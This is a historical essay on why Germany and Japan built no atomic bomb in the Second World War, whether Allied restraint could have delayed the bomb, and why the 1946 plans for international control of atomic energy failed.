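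The German army gave up on a bomb in the winter of 1941, when its advance had stalled outside Moscow. On 5 December Erich Schumann, the head of army research, told the institutes that uranium work could continue only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. Popp and de Klerk say this meant within nine months. After a conference on 16 December the army decided to cut its funding for the project and hand it back to the Research Council, though Diebner's own group continued working at an army site near Berlin.

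German army officials knew that a bomb was possible in principle. In February 1942 they estimated that one would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material. *New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005) compares this with the American estimate of 2 to 100 kilograms three months earlier. The Americans took their figure as a reason to speed up. They expected a long war in which a bomb might be decisive, while the Germans wanted weapons they could use almost at once.

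In June 1942 (on 6 June, according to Reed), the new armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicists because some officers had become interested in a bomb. Heisenberg told him that Germany could not produce one, because nobody had a way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor. He also offered to build cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that physicists needed to make plutonium samples before they had a reactor. Heisenberg declined the offer, saying that Germany lacked the experience.

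He did want the research to continue, and he cited American work to argue for it. He said in his June lecture, the text of which Karlsch and Walker describe, that many of the best American laboratories were studying uranium and that nuclear energy might prove decisive if the war with America lasted several years. So officials in Berlin also heard a version of the race argument, but they funded only research in response.

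### The reactor at Haigerloch

In the spring of 1942 Döpel and Heisenberg built a small pile at Leipzig that gave off slightly more neutrons than they put into it. Fermi's group in Chicago reached the same stage within a month or two. But the Leipzig pile held only 140 kilograms of heavy water and 570 kilograms of uranium, while Fermi's contained about 32 tonnes of graphite. A fire destroyed the Leipzig pile in June, and Fermi had a working reactor by December.

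German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Heisenberg and Diebner ran rival groups that competed for the same uranium and heavy water, and from 1943 Allied bombing drove their institutes out of Berlin. In early 1945 Heisenberg's group took most of the uranium and about half the heavy water to Haigerloch, a small town in south-west Germany, and built an experimental reactor in a cellar cut into the rock. They hung 664 cubes of uranium on wires in a tank, poured in 1,400 litres of heavy water and surrounded the tank with graphite.

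Park, Zhao and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, reconstructed this reactor from archival records and simulated it. They found that in an endless lattice of the same cubes and heavy water, each round of fission would have produced about 1.12 times as many neutrons as the last, so the reaction would have grown. But in the reactor's tank, about 16 per cent of the neutrons leaked out or were lost in the graphite. Multiplying 1.12 by the remaining 0.84 gives a k of about 0.94, short of the 1.0 that a chain reaction needs. At that value, each neutron from an outside source leads to about sixteen in total before the reaction dies away.

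After the war, Heisenberg claimed that a "relatively small amount" of extra uranium, or about 50% more heavy water, would probably have been enough to make his reactor work. Park and colleagues calculate that he needed at least 1,500 uranium cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water. Germany had made enough uranium metal for 2,374 cubes, but it produced only about 2,640 litres of heavy water of the required purity during the entire war, so the reactor would have failed even if the rival German groups had pooled all their materials.

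The missing heavy water, roughly 750 litres, was about five months' output from the Norwegian plant at its best. Allied sabotage and bombing stopped production there in 1943, and may well have prevented Germany from achieving its first chain reaction. But even with a chain reaction, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. After their own first chain reaction, American engineers needed almost two more years to start the first of the large Hanford reactors.

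Surviving pieces of German reactor fuel support this account. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s* (Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues, 2015) found plutonium-239 and uranium-236 in them only in the traces that occur naturally. A reactor that had run for any length of time would have left more of both.

Rainer Karlsch, a Berlin historian, claims that a group under Diebner tested a nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945. He describes the device as a hollow shell of ordinary explosive around a little enriched uranium and some fusion fuel, and cites witnesses who said the test killed several hundred prisoners. Karlsch and Walker concede that it is unclear whether any nuclear reaction took place. In 2006 Germany's national measurement institute tested soil from the supposed site and found no evidence of a nuclear explosion, according to History News Network's *Soil tests in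 Germany reveal no evidence of 'Hitler's Atom Bomb'*. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident could explain the radioactivity there. The claim rests on witnesses and on documents that show interest in such weapons, rather than on physical evidence, and most historians have not accepted it.

### What a German crash programme would have needed

Germany never made an industrial effort to build a bomb, so the failure at Haigerloch does not show whether such an effort could have succeeded. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) try to answer this in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, using figures from the Manhattan Project and Germany's V-2 rocket programme. The V-2 indicates how much Germany could spend on one new weapon in the second half of the war. About 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on it, and a third of them died.

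The table uses their figures, except for German heavy water, where it follows Park and colleagues. It converts marks at the 1940 rate of 2.5 to the dollar.

| | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear programme | $2 billion | 10 million marks ($4 million) |
| V-2 programme | – | 2 billion marks ($800 million) |
| Workforce | 125,000 at the peak of the Manhattan Project | 60,000 forced labourers on the V-2 |
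| Electricity generated in a year | 270 billion kWh (1943–45 average) | 85 billion kWh (1943) |
| Heavy water produced by 1945 | about 30 tonnes, including Canada's | 2.8 tonnes |

The German economy was a little under half the size of the American one, so Popp and colleagues estimate that two billion marks was about as large a burden for Germany as two billion dollars was for the United States.

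They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion and by mid-August 1945 had made only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb. Its magnetic separation plant alone used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in just under two years. By the end of the war the whole site was using nearly 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, which would have been about 3 per cent of Germany's.

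The conclusion is sound, but cost is not the best argument for it. Popp and colleagues put the price of Oak Ridge at three times that of the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it was one and a half times. A government that badly wanted a bomb might have found that much money and 3 per cent of its electricity. A bigger obstacle was that German scientists had no working method of separating uranium isotopes. Harteck and his colleague Wilhelm Groth spent two years on the heated tubes that Clusius had invented, and gave up in 1941 because the tubes barely separated the isotopes in uranium gas. They then turned to centrifuges, which never got beyond the experimental stage. And, as von Weizsäcker later pointed out, the Allies would have bombed any plant as large as Oak Ridge.

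Plutonium was more promising. The Hanford plant cost $390 million, about half as much as the V-2. A reactor running on natural uranium makes roughly three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt German reactor could have made the 6 kilograms needed for one bomb in about 80 days. Popp and colleagues think the money and labour for a few such bombs were "possibly within the capacity" of Nazi Germany.

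Time was much scarcer. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce four bombs, after three years of preliminary research that a well-run programme might have shortened. A German programme might therefore have taken four years in all. If Germany needed several bombs by the Normandy landings in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest, to change the course of the war, it had to start by about the middle of 1940. German physicists learned only that summer that a reactor would make a new element suitable for a bomb, so Germany would have had to start almost as soon as anyone could have proposed the project.

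A programme that did start then would have had to solve several problems without serious delay:

- Germany had no cyclotron capable of making plutonium to study. Bothe's, at Heidelberg, began working only in 1944.
- It had far too little reactor material. Estimates of its wartime output of uranium metal range from 5 to nearly 14 tonnes, while the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100. The Belgian uranium that so worried Groves never reached the physicists.
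- The reactors, and the plants to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, would probably have had to go into caverns to survive bombing.
- Implosion requires detonators that fire within about a millionth of a second of one another. German engineers knew a lot about shaped explosives, which might have given them an advantage here.

Popp and colleagues call success by 1944 "not totally impossible but very unlikely". Two of them, Popp and de Klerk, were less cautious in 2023, when they put the cost of a first plutonium bomb at about 100 million marks. They divided the cost of the American plants by the number of bombs those plants could make in a year. But a country that wants only one bomb still has to pay for a reactor and a separation plant before it gets any plutonium.

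The 1944 deadline applies to bombs that could have changed the outcome of the war. The Allies also had good reason to fear a single bomb in early 1945, which could have destroyed much of London or Antwerp even though it could not have saved Germany.

### Whether the German scientists tried

In 1940 hardly anyone in Germany asked for a crash programme to build a bomb. France had just fallen, and the war seemed nearly won. Historians disagree about whether the physicists would have wanted such a programme.

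Walker concluded in 2024, in a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, that whether Germany tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'". He thinks the Nazi state did not try, if trying means making an enormous industrial effort, but that the scientists did, if it means working as hard as possible with the materials available. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but "disagree sharply" about the scientists. They argue that the Germans neither tried nor failed to build a bomb, because the project was only ever meant to explore what fission could do.

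Their best evidence is how little work the Germans did on the bomb itself. Nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which took two people a few days. The army's February 1942 review praised plutonium in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters, based on some 140 secret reports, contained no work on it. The Germans also didn't study plutonium with the cyclotrons they captured in Paris and Copenhagen. Heisenberg helped block a plan to bring the Copenhagen machine to Germany, and Wolfgang Gentner, the German physicist in charge in Paris, kept the project's members away from the cyclotron there.

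Walker has evidence of real interest in a bomb. In 1941 von Weizsäcker drafted a patent application that described making plutonium in a reactor, separating it chemically and using it in a bomb. He resubmitted it that November with every mention of a bomb removed. In March 1941 he also reported to the army on a visit to Bohr in Copenhagen. He said that he had encouraged Bohr to believe the Germans were not working on uranium, and that he had brought back copies of important American papers. He would hardly have volunteered for this if he had been trying to keep the bomb from Hitler.

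Walker's view seems to have shifted. In 2005 he and Karlsch wrote that Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker "did not try as hard as they could" to make nuclear weapons, and contrasted them with Diebner and with Walther Gerlach, who ran the project from 1944. Popp and colleagues now take a similar view.

From the summer of 1945, British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed his own government. Otto Hahn told his colleagues that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, "you're all second raters".

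That evening Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium-235. He reasoned that about 80 rounds of doubling would split enough nuclei for a large explosion. A neutron that travels 6 centimetres between collisions, and changes direction at random each time, will typically be √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from where it started after 80 steps. Heisenberg took this distance as the radius of the bomb. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 12 tonnes.

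His mistake was to require nearly all the neutrons to stay inside for the entire explosion. The reaction grows whenever k is above 1, which is possible in a far smaller sphere. On 14 August he gave the other prisoners a lecture in which the critical radius was 6.2 centimetres, or about 19 kilograms.

Popp and de Klerk infer that Heisenberg had never done the calculation before. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, defend his competence. They think he used the cruder picture because Hahn was a chemist, and show that he could have derived the right formula from his own reactor theory of 1939–40. But they agree that he did not give the army this derivation. If he could solve the problem in a week once he had a reason to, he probably had not spent much of the war on it.

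The transcripts have weaknesses. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that the German originals are lost, that the scientists may have suspected there were microphones, and that some of them, including Diebner, said very little. The prisoners were also preparing their defence. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, says they began to claim at Farm Hall that they had worked on reactors out of principle. Heisenberg later also claimed that he had visited Bohr in September 1941 to seek his help in preventing all atomic bombs. Bohr denied this in letters he drafted but never sent, and Walker thinks Heisenberg was there to find out what the Americans were doing.

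In 2023 Popp and de Klerk made a stronger claim than the recordings support. They listed twelve oddities of the project, observed that all caused delay, and concluded that "there must have been a strategy" to avoid a bomb. One of the twelve was the decision to reject graphite, which Popp and colleagues now accept was correct. Most of the others have ordinary explanations, such as the rivalry between Heisenberg and Diebner, or fear of promising Hitler a weapon and failing to deliver it. In 2026 they left the question of motive open, writing that "we will never know".

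The argument that German scientists did not work as hard as they could towards a bomb is stronger than Walker's case against it, because they never calculated the bomb's critical mass. But any reluctance they felt probably did not stop Germany from building one. The army had decided by early 1942 that it could not have a bomb in time, and the scientists' honest technical advice supported that decision.

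### Japan's two projects

Japan also lost the war without a bomb. It divided its much smaller effort between the army and the navy. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) compares the two countries' scientists and the support they received.

The army's project, Ni-Go, took its name from Yoshio Nishina, who had studied with Bohr and ran the nuclear laboratory at the Riken institute in Tokyo. His group tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, a method Harteck had abandoned. They built one separation column, which produced no measurable enrichment before an American air raid destroyed the building in the spring of 1945. Bunsaku Arakatsu led the navy's project, F-Go, at Kyoto. He chose centrifuges, but his group was still designing one when the war ended. Each project had at most a few dozen scientists.

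Japan was very short of uranium. Searches at home and in occupied Asia turned up very little usable ore. In 1945 Germany sent about 560 kilograms of uranium oxide to Japan by submarine, but the crew surrendered to the Americans after Germany's defeat. Even with perfect separation, the cargo would have yielded only about 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235.

By 1939 Japan had two working cyclotrons, which gave it one advantage over Germany. But its physicists were no more hopeful than Heisenberg was about a wartime bomb. In 1943 a navy committee under Nishina concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States would probably not build one before the war ended.

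Few records of Japan's nuclear work survive. The best known are notes of meetings in 1943 and 1944 that the chemist Paul Kuroda kept for decades, and *The Kuroda Papers* (Rider, Hehl and Injerd, 2017) warns that even their dates may be wrong. The American writer Robert Wilcox claims that Japan tested a bomb at Hungnam, in what is now North Korea, on 12 August 1945, but Grunden disputes this, according to History News Network. Japan had no enriched uranium and no reactor, so it had no material for such a bomb.

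The Allies do not seem to have feared a Japanese bomb much, which fits Rotblat's memory of his colleagues. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee warned that the United States might have to endure "the first punishing blows" of atomic bombs before it could reply, but Makhijani reports that the committee meant German bombs.

### When the danger passed

The race argument was strongest in 1940. Germany had a head start, able physicists, the world's only large heavy-water plant and, from that summer, the idea of plutonium. A crash programme was still possible, and nobody in Britain could have known that the German government would not order one. Even so, the chance of a German bomb was small. To use invented numbers, if there was a one in four chance that Germany would launch such a programme and a one in five chance that it would then succeed in time, the chance of a bomb would be 5 per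 cent. By the thresholds in "The case for building the bomb before Germany could", a 5 per cent chance would justify building first only if the long-run harm of an early Allied bomb was small compared with that of a German monopoly.

By the summer of 1942, Germany's chance of getting a bomb was much smaller. If it had decided then to build one after all and had matched the American pace exactly, its first bomb would have been ready in the summer of 1945, after its surrender. Compton sent Bush his alarmed memo about two weeks after Heisenberg told Speer that Germany could not make a bomb.

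The American programme had spent little by then, so the United States built almost all of its bomb factories after Germany had decided against building any. The Allies did not know about Germany's decision, though they had some hints. Popp and colleagues report that Peierls, who read the German physics journals for British intelligence, found no sign of a crash programme. The danger that justified British and American research in 1940 and 1941 was real, if unlikely, but the much larger spending that followed was a response to a German bomb programme that did not exist.

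## Whether restraint would have delayed the bomb, and whether states could have agreed on it

The Allies mistakenly believed they were racing Germany to the bomb. Haydn Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that the United States had no rival at all, because Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all lacked a serious bomb programme during the war. In his account, the United States made its enormous effort only because leading scientists asked for one and then joined it. After the war, a government would have found it harder to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP in a year on such a project, so the scientists brought the bomb forward "by perhaps a decade". The Soviet Union caught up within four years only because its spies had taken so much from the Americans. Without the American effort, the bomb might not have arrived until the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953,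 when Belfield thinks the prospects for international control might have been much better.

Belfield calls the scientists' choices between 1939 and 1942 defensible, and is more troubled that the work went on after the news about Germany arrived in 1944. But stopping in late 1944 would not have delayed the bomb by a decade, because the factories already existed. A long delay would have required the United States to keep the work at the level of laboratory research in 1942, when restraint was hardest to justify because Compton and Conant believed that Germany might be ahead.

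### Whether the Americans and the British would have waited

A few people made a large difference to the American decision. Ord describes how Lyman Briggs, who ran the uranium committee, filed away the British MAUD report in 1941 without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men argued for building a bomb. Szilard later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

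This supports Belfield's claim that the programme needed scientists to argue for it, but it does not show what would have happened if they had kept quiet. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, objects to this kind of question because nobody can "tweak one variable in the past" and know the result. If Oliphant had stayed at home, someone else might have asked about the report a few months later.

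Britain is a bigger difficulty for Belfield because, as the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), it decided to build a bomb before Roosevelt did. Britain later put its own programme aside because it had more urgent uses for its resources, and sent its experts to join the Americans. Without an American programme to join, Britain probably could not have built the plants during the war, but it would still have had the physicists, the MAUD report and a government that wanted the weapon. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, five months before Stalin died. It had the advantage of knowing that a bomb worked, but it had also spent years without a full programme of its own. So American restraint alone might not have been enough, even if the Soviet Union had done nothing.

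A peacetime programme also need not have cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in a year. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) that the Manhattan Project cost so much mainly because it was rushed. When its leaders had three possible methods, they paid for all three in case two failed. Later programmes were much cheaper. Ord gives the example of centrifuges, which small American and Soviet teams got to work after the war using engineering techniques that already existed. These separated uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the wartime methods. A US government that would not pay for another Oak Ridge might have paid for centrifuges, especially once it was worried about the Soviet Union.

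### What the Soviet Union owed to spies and to Hiroshima

Soviet physicists understood the bomb before their country had a programme. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. They started from a paper that Peierls had published openly. The German invasion that June stopped their work.

The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941 through the British spy John Cairncross, about the time Bush was describing it to Roosevelt. The report led to an American bomb programme, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge of the Soviet bomb project, first saw the report about a year later and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues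 had thought.

Even then the Soviet project stayed small. Ord counts about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Holloway estimates around a thousand people by early 1945. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400.

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

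Ord explains why proof that the bomb worked mattered so much by comparing the decision to build one to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government had to commit a fortune without knowing how much would be enough, and if it stopped short it got nothing. Suppose a bomb is worth V to a government, the programme costs C, and the chance of success is q. The programme is worth starting if q × V > C. If the bomb were hypothetically worth four times its cost, the government should start only if it thought success at least 25 per cent likely. Hiroshima pushed q close to 1 for any large industrial country. It also raised V for Stalin, because a rival now had the weapon. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against them.

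Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended going ahead with one, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. After Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb programme early in 1950, Beria asked at once for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within the month.

Ord reports estimates that spies saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first bomb. He also warned them that stray fissions would make a gun-type plutonium bomb fail. Soviet physicists could not have discovered this themselves, because they had no plutonium to test.

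The estimate of one to two years covers only the time the Soviets gained from spying. The historian Richard Rhodes puts the gain at two years, mainly because spies told the Soviets about plutonium in March 1943, when they would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945 from Smyth's account of the project, which the United States published that month. His figure therefore measures how much earlier the spies supplied information that the Americans later published. Without an American programme there would have been no design to steal, no Smyth report and no Hiroshima, and the Soviet bomb would have come much more than two years later. Belfield gives too much credit to espionage, but correcting this strengthens his argument, because the proof that a bomb worked also came from the American programme.

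Belfield's argument is weakest on what Stalin would have done in the years before 1953. According to Holloway, Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and spent heavily after 1945 on rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for it. He would hardly have closed a nuclear laboratory that he had kept going through the battle of Stalingrad. The laboratory had the MAUD report, and its physicists knew how much uranium-235 a bomb would take. If the Americans and the British had both held back, the Soviet Union might have been the first country to build a bomb.

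### How long a delay

Restraint would have had to delay the bomb by more than seven and a half years for it to arrive after Stalin's death in 1953. The Soviet crash programme took four years, with a stolen design and the knowledge that a bomb could work. A country that started in about 1948 without either advantage, and worked at a peacetime pace, would probably have needed at least five. A delay past 1953 is therefore plausible if no government started much sooner, but I would not be surprised by a delay of only five years.

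Barak expects that restraint would have delayed the bomb by "several years", after which several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. Barak reasons that a new technology gets cheaper over time, so more countries can afford it by the time anyone builds it. The centrifuge fits this reasoning well. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, but that does not settle whether Barak is right, because the last four had an example to follow.

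He does not say whether that would have been better or worse. It would have avoided a period in which only one country had the bomb and could attack others before they got it. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union during the four years of the American monopoly, and that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten it with war. The American public was tired of war, and the government did not attack. But if several countries had been close to a bomb, each would have had reason to fear that another would finish first, and this time the fear might have been correct.

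### What delay would have cost, and what it would have spared

Without a bomb, the Allies would have had to end the war with Japan some other way. Ord thinks it unclear whether the Soviet Union would have attacked Japan without Hiroshima, and whether such an attack would have made the emperor surrender. Holloway's evidence strongly suggests that the Soviet Union would have invaded Manchuria that August anyway. Stalin had already moved half a million troops to the Far East and set a date, and Hiroshima made him bring the attack forward by 48 hours. Historians still disagree about whether Japan would then have surrendered within weeks or fought on until the Americans invaded.

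The bombs killed about 140,000 people at Hiroshima within five months and, by Ord's figures, about 80,000 at Nagasaki. The fire raid on Tokyo in March had killed 100,000 in a day. A few more months of such raids and of fighting in Asia could have killed as many people as the two bombs did, and an invasion could have killed far more. But the Allies could also have offered better terms. They insisted on unconditional surrender, a phrase that Roosevelt later admitted had popped into his mind during a broadcast in 1943. Ord considers the demand militarily unnecessary, and some of the lives that the bomb may have saved were at risk only because the Allies insisted on it.

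Restraint might also have meant losing the peaceful uses of nuclear research. In his 1939 letter, Einstein had predicted both power and "large quantities of new radium-like elements", and in 1945 many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines. Reactors did go on to generate electricity and to make radioactive isotopes that doctors use to find and treat disease. Restraint would have delayed these benefits, since the bomb programme paid for the first reactors, but it need not have prevented them. Ord notes that all five of the great powers began work on reactors before they knew that a reactor could make bomb material. The harder problem is that reactors do make such material, so a government that gave up the bomb but kept its reactors would have been partway to a plutonium bomb.

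The arms race has to be weighed against these costs. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in the world in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. Holloway puts the total at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. He says an early American war plan would have killed perhaps 600 million people, not counting deaths from any Soviet retaliation. Belfield suggests that the race might have been less intense if nobody had believed that the bomb had ended a war. Teller made the opposite case in July 1945, arguing that using the bomb would show people how terrible it was. Ord thinks that both effects were real and does not know which was stronger. Without Hiroshima, some government might have learned the same lesson later, by using a larger bomb against an enemy able to retaliate.

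Many people also credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. The best evidence comes from the years after both had hydrogen bombs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, each wrote that the other knew what a war would mean, and Holloway believes this helped restrain them. But the crisis was itself about nuclear missiles, and Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, a risk that counts against the weapons.

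A delay of five to ten years would have removed the bomb from an earlier period, when its value as a deterrent is more doubtful. Stalin did not expect an American attack in the late 1940s and, on Holloway's account, wanted to avoid a war. A Russian weapons laboratory later calculated that even the thousand or so bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough to win a war. American officials did think the bomb was protecting Western Europe while their army went home. They may have been right, but there is little sign that Stalin was planning the invasion they feared.

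### Why nobody could inspect Germany

An agreement could in theory have spared governments the choice between racing to build the bomb and hoping that their enemies would not build it. During the war it would have had to include Germany, and nobody could have checked whether Germany was keeping its promise. Inspectors would have needed to visit laboratories and factories in a country that the Allies were bombing, and the Allies could have used any list of inspection sites to choose targets. A German refusal to allow inspections would not have shown that Germany was building a bomb, because every country at war keeps strangers out of its factories.

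*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that states have sometimes limited weapons even in war. But it is much easier to see whether an enemy is using a weapon, such as poison gas, than whether its physicists are designing one. Checking would have been little easier in the last months of peace, between the published discovery of fission in January 1939 and the invasion of Poland in September, because there were no nuclear plants to inspect, only physicists with neutron sources.

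### Bohr's appeal

The Soviet Union was different because it was an ally. Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and to start negotiating about what would follow. In a July 1944 memorandum, he asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and a "guarantee of common security". He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to the existing plants.

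Accounts differ on whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt. Ord writes that he did, and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and that Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right, since Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces and he initialed a rejection of the proposal within weeks.

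Ord sees little risk in Bohr's plan, because Soviet spies had already taken the secrets it would have shared. That judgment relies on hindsight and doesn't settle what the plan would have gained. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research but changed his mind by the end. He believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. He still thinks Truman should have spoken plainly at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force, but Stalin knew what he meant. An honest conversation might have left less bitterness, though Holloway concedes that Stalin could have taken it as a threat.

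### What control of uranium ore could do

While Bohr was arguing for openness, Groves was trying to keep other countries from getting uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Groves believed that the Soviet Union could not use its poorer ore without a "revolution in extraction techniques".

Denying the Soviets uranium did cause them serious trouble. In August 1945 they did not know where they would get enough of it. The Americans had taken a thousand tons from Stassfurt, in what was about to become the Soviet zone of Germany. Khariton's search party found another hundred tons of uranium oxide that the Americans had missed, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. If a hundred tons made that much difference, denying a rival ore could clearly delay its program.

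The Anglo-American attempt to monopolise uranium could not have delayed a Soviet bomb by much. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and once uranium was a priority they found it elsewhere too. Low-grade uranium ore is common, and a country that badly wants a bomb will pay to extract the uranium. Bush and Conant had warned in September 1944 that the United States could not monopolise the raw material. A single uranium-235 bomb took only about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, so a monopoly would have had to be almost perfect. The buying also did some harm. Soviet spies had reported it by February 1945, which gave Stalin evidence that his allies were working against him.

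Ore was more promising as the basis of an agreement. Mines are hard to hide, and every route to a bomb began with one.

### The plans of 1946

The most detailed American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, built on this fact. It was named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, but consultants led by Oppenheimer worked out the plan. They assumed that inspection alone would fail, because if countries owned their own mines and plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with them. The consultants proposed instead that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work. Any government running its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

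The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Countries could run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was meant to be unusable in a bomb, but this part would not have worked because no such fuel was possible.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he changed it. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own. The table is based on Zaidi and Dafoe's summaries.

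| Plan | Who would control the technology | What would happen to American bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acheson–Lilienthal (March 1946) | A UN authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The United States hands them over in the last stage, with no date set |
| Baruch (June 1946) | A UN authority runs the dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine uranium; no country can veto punishment | The United States gives them up only after controls are working |
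| Gromyko (June 1946) | Each country bans the bomb and punishes offenders under its own laws; the Security Council keeps its veto | The United States destroys them within three months |

The two governments disagreed most about which steps should come first. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union would have given up its secrets first, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Baruch did promise to eliminate the whole American stockpile eventually. But Stalin would have had to trust that promise for years. Gromyko's plan required just as much trust from the Americans, who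 would have disarmed first with no good way to check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the veto, which mattered less than he thought. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it even if it used its veto.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it.

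Inspection was the deepest problem. To reassure Washington that there were no hidden nuclear plants, inspectors would have needed to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. They would then have learned where all the plants were, while only the United States had atomic bombs to drop on them. Stalin would not have accepted inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to run that risk. American officials expected to keep their lead for many years, and Groves described American and Soviet industry as an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The officials were also reluctant to give up their main deterrent while Soviet troops were in the middle of Europe. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb.

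Documents from Stalin's archive, described in Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), show that Stalin was willing to endorse inspection in public. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved. But Holloway doubts that he or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on having his own bomb.

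### Whether later talks would have gone better

Zaidi and Dafoe list the changes that might have made an agreement possible, and two of them support Belfield's argument. The first is if Stalin had died in 1945, because one historian has speculated that his successors might have been more accommodating. The second is if the two powers had been equal in nuclear and conventional weapons. If nobody had built a bomb by 1953, there would have been no American monopoly to bargain over and no dispute about who should disarm first.

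Other obstacles would have remained, such as the need for inspectors to search the Soviet Union. Leaders would also have had less reason to take control seriously, since those who did so were moved by seeing what the bomb could do. Khrushchev said that he could not sleep after officials showed him a film about nuclear weapons in 1953. In Belfield's alternative history, there would have been no such film. Soviet physicists warned their leaders in 1954 that a war with hydrogen bombs could end all life on earth. Holloway, however, finds it hard to separate the effect of the hydrogen bomb from the effect of Stalin's death.

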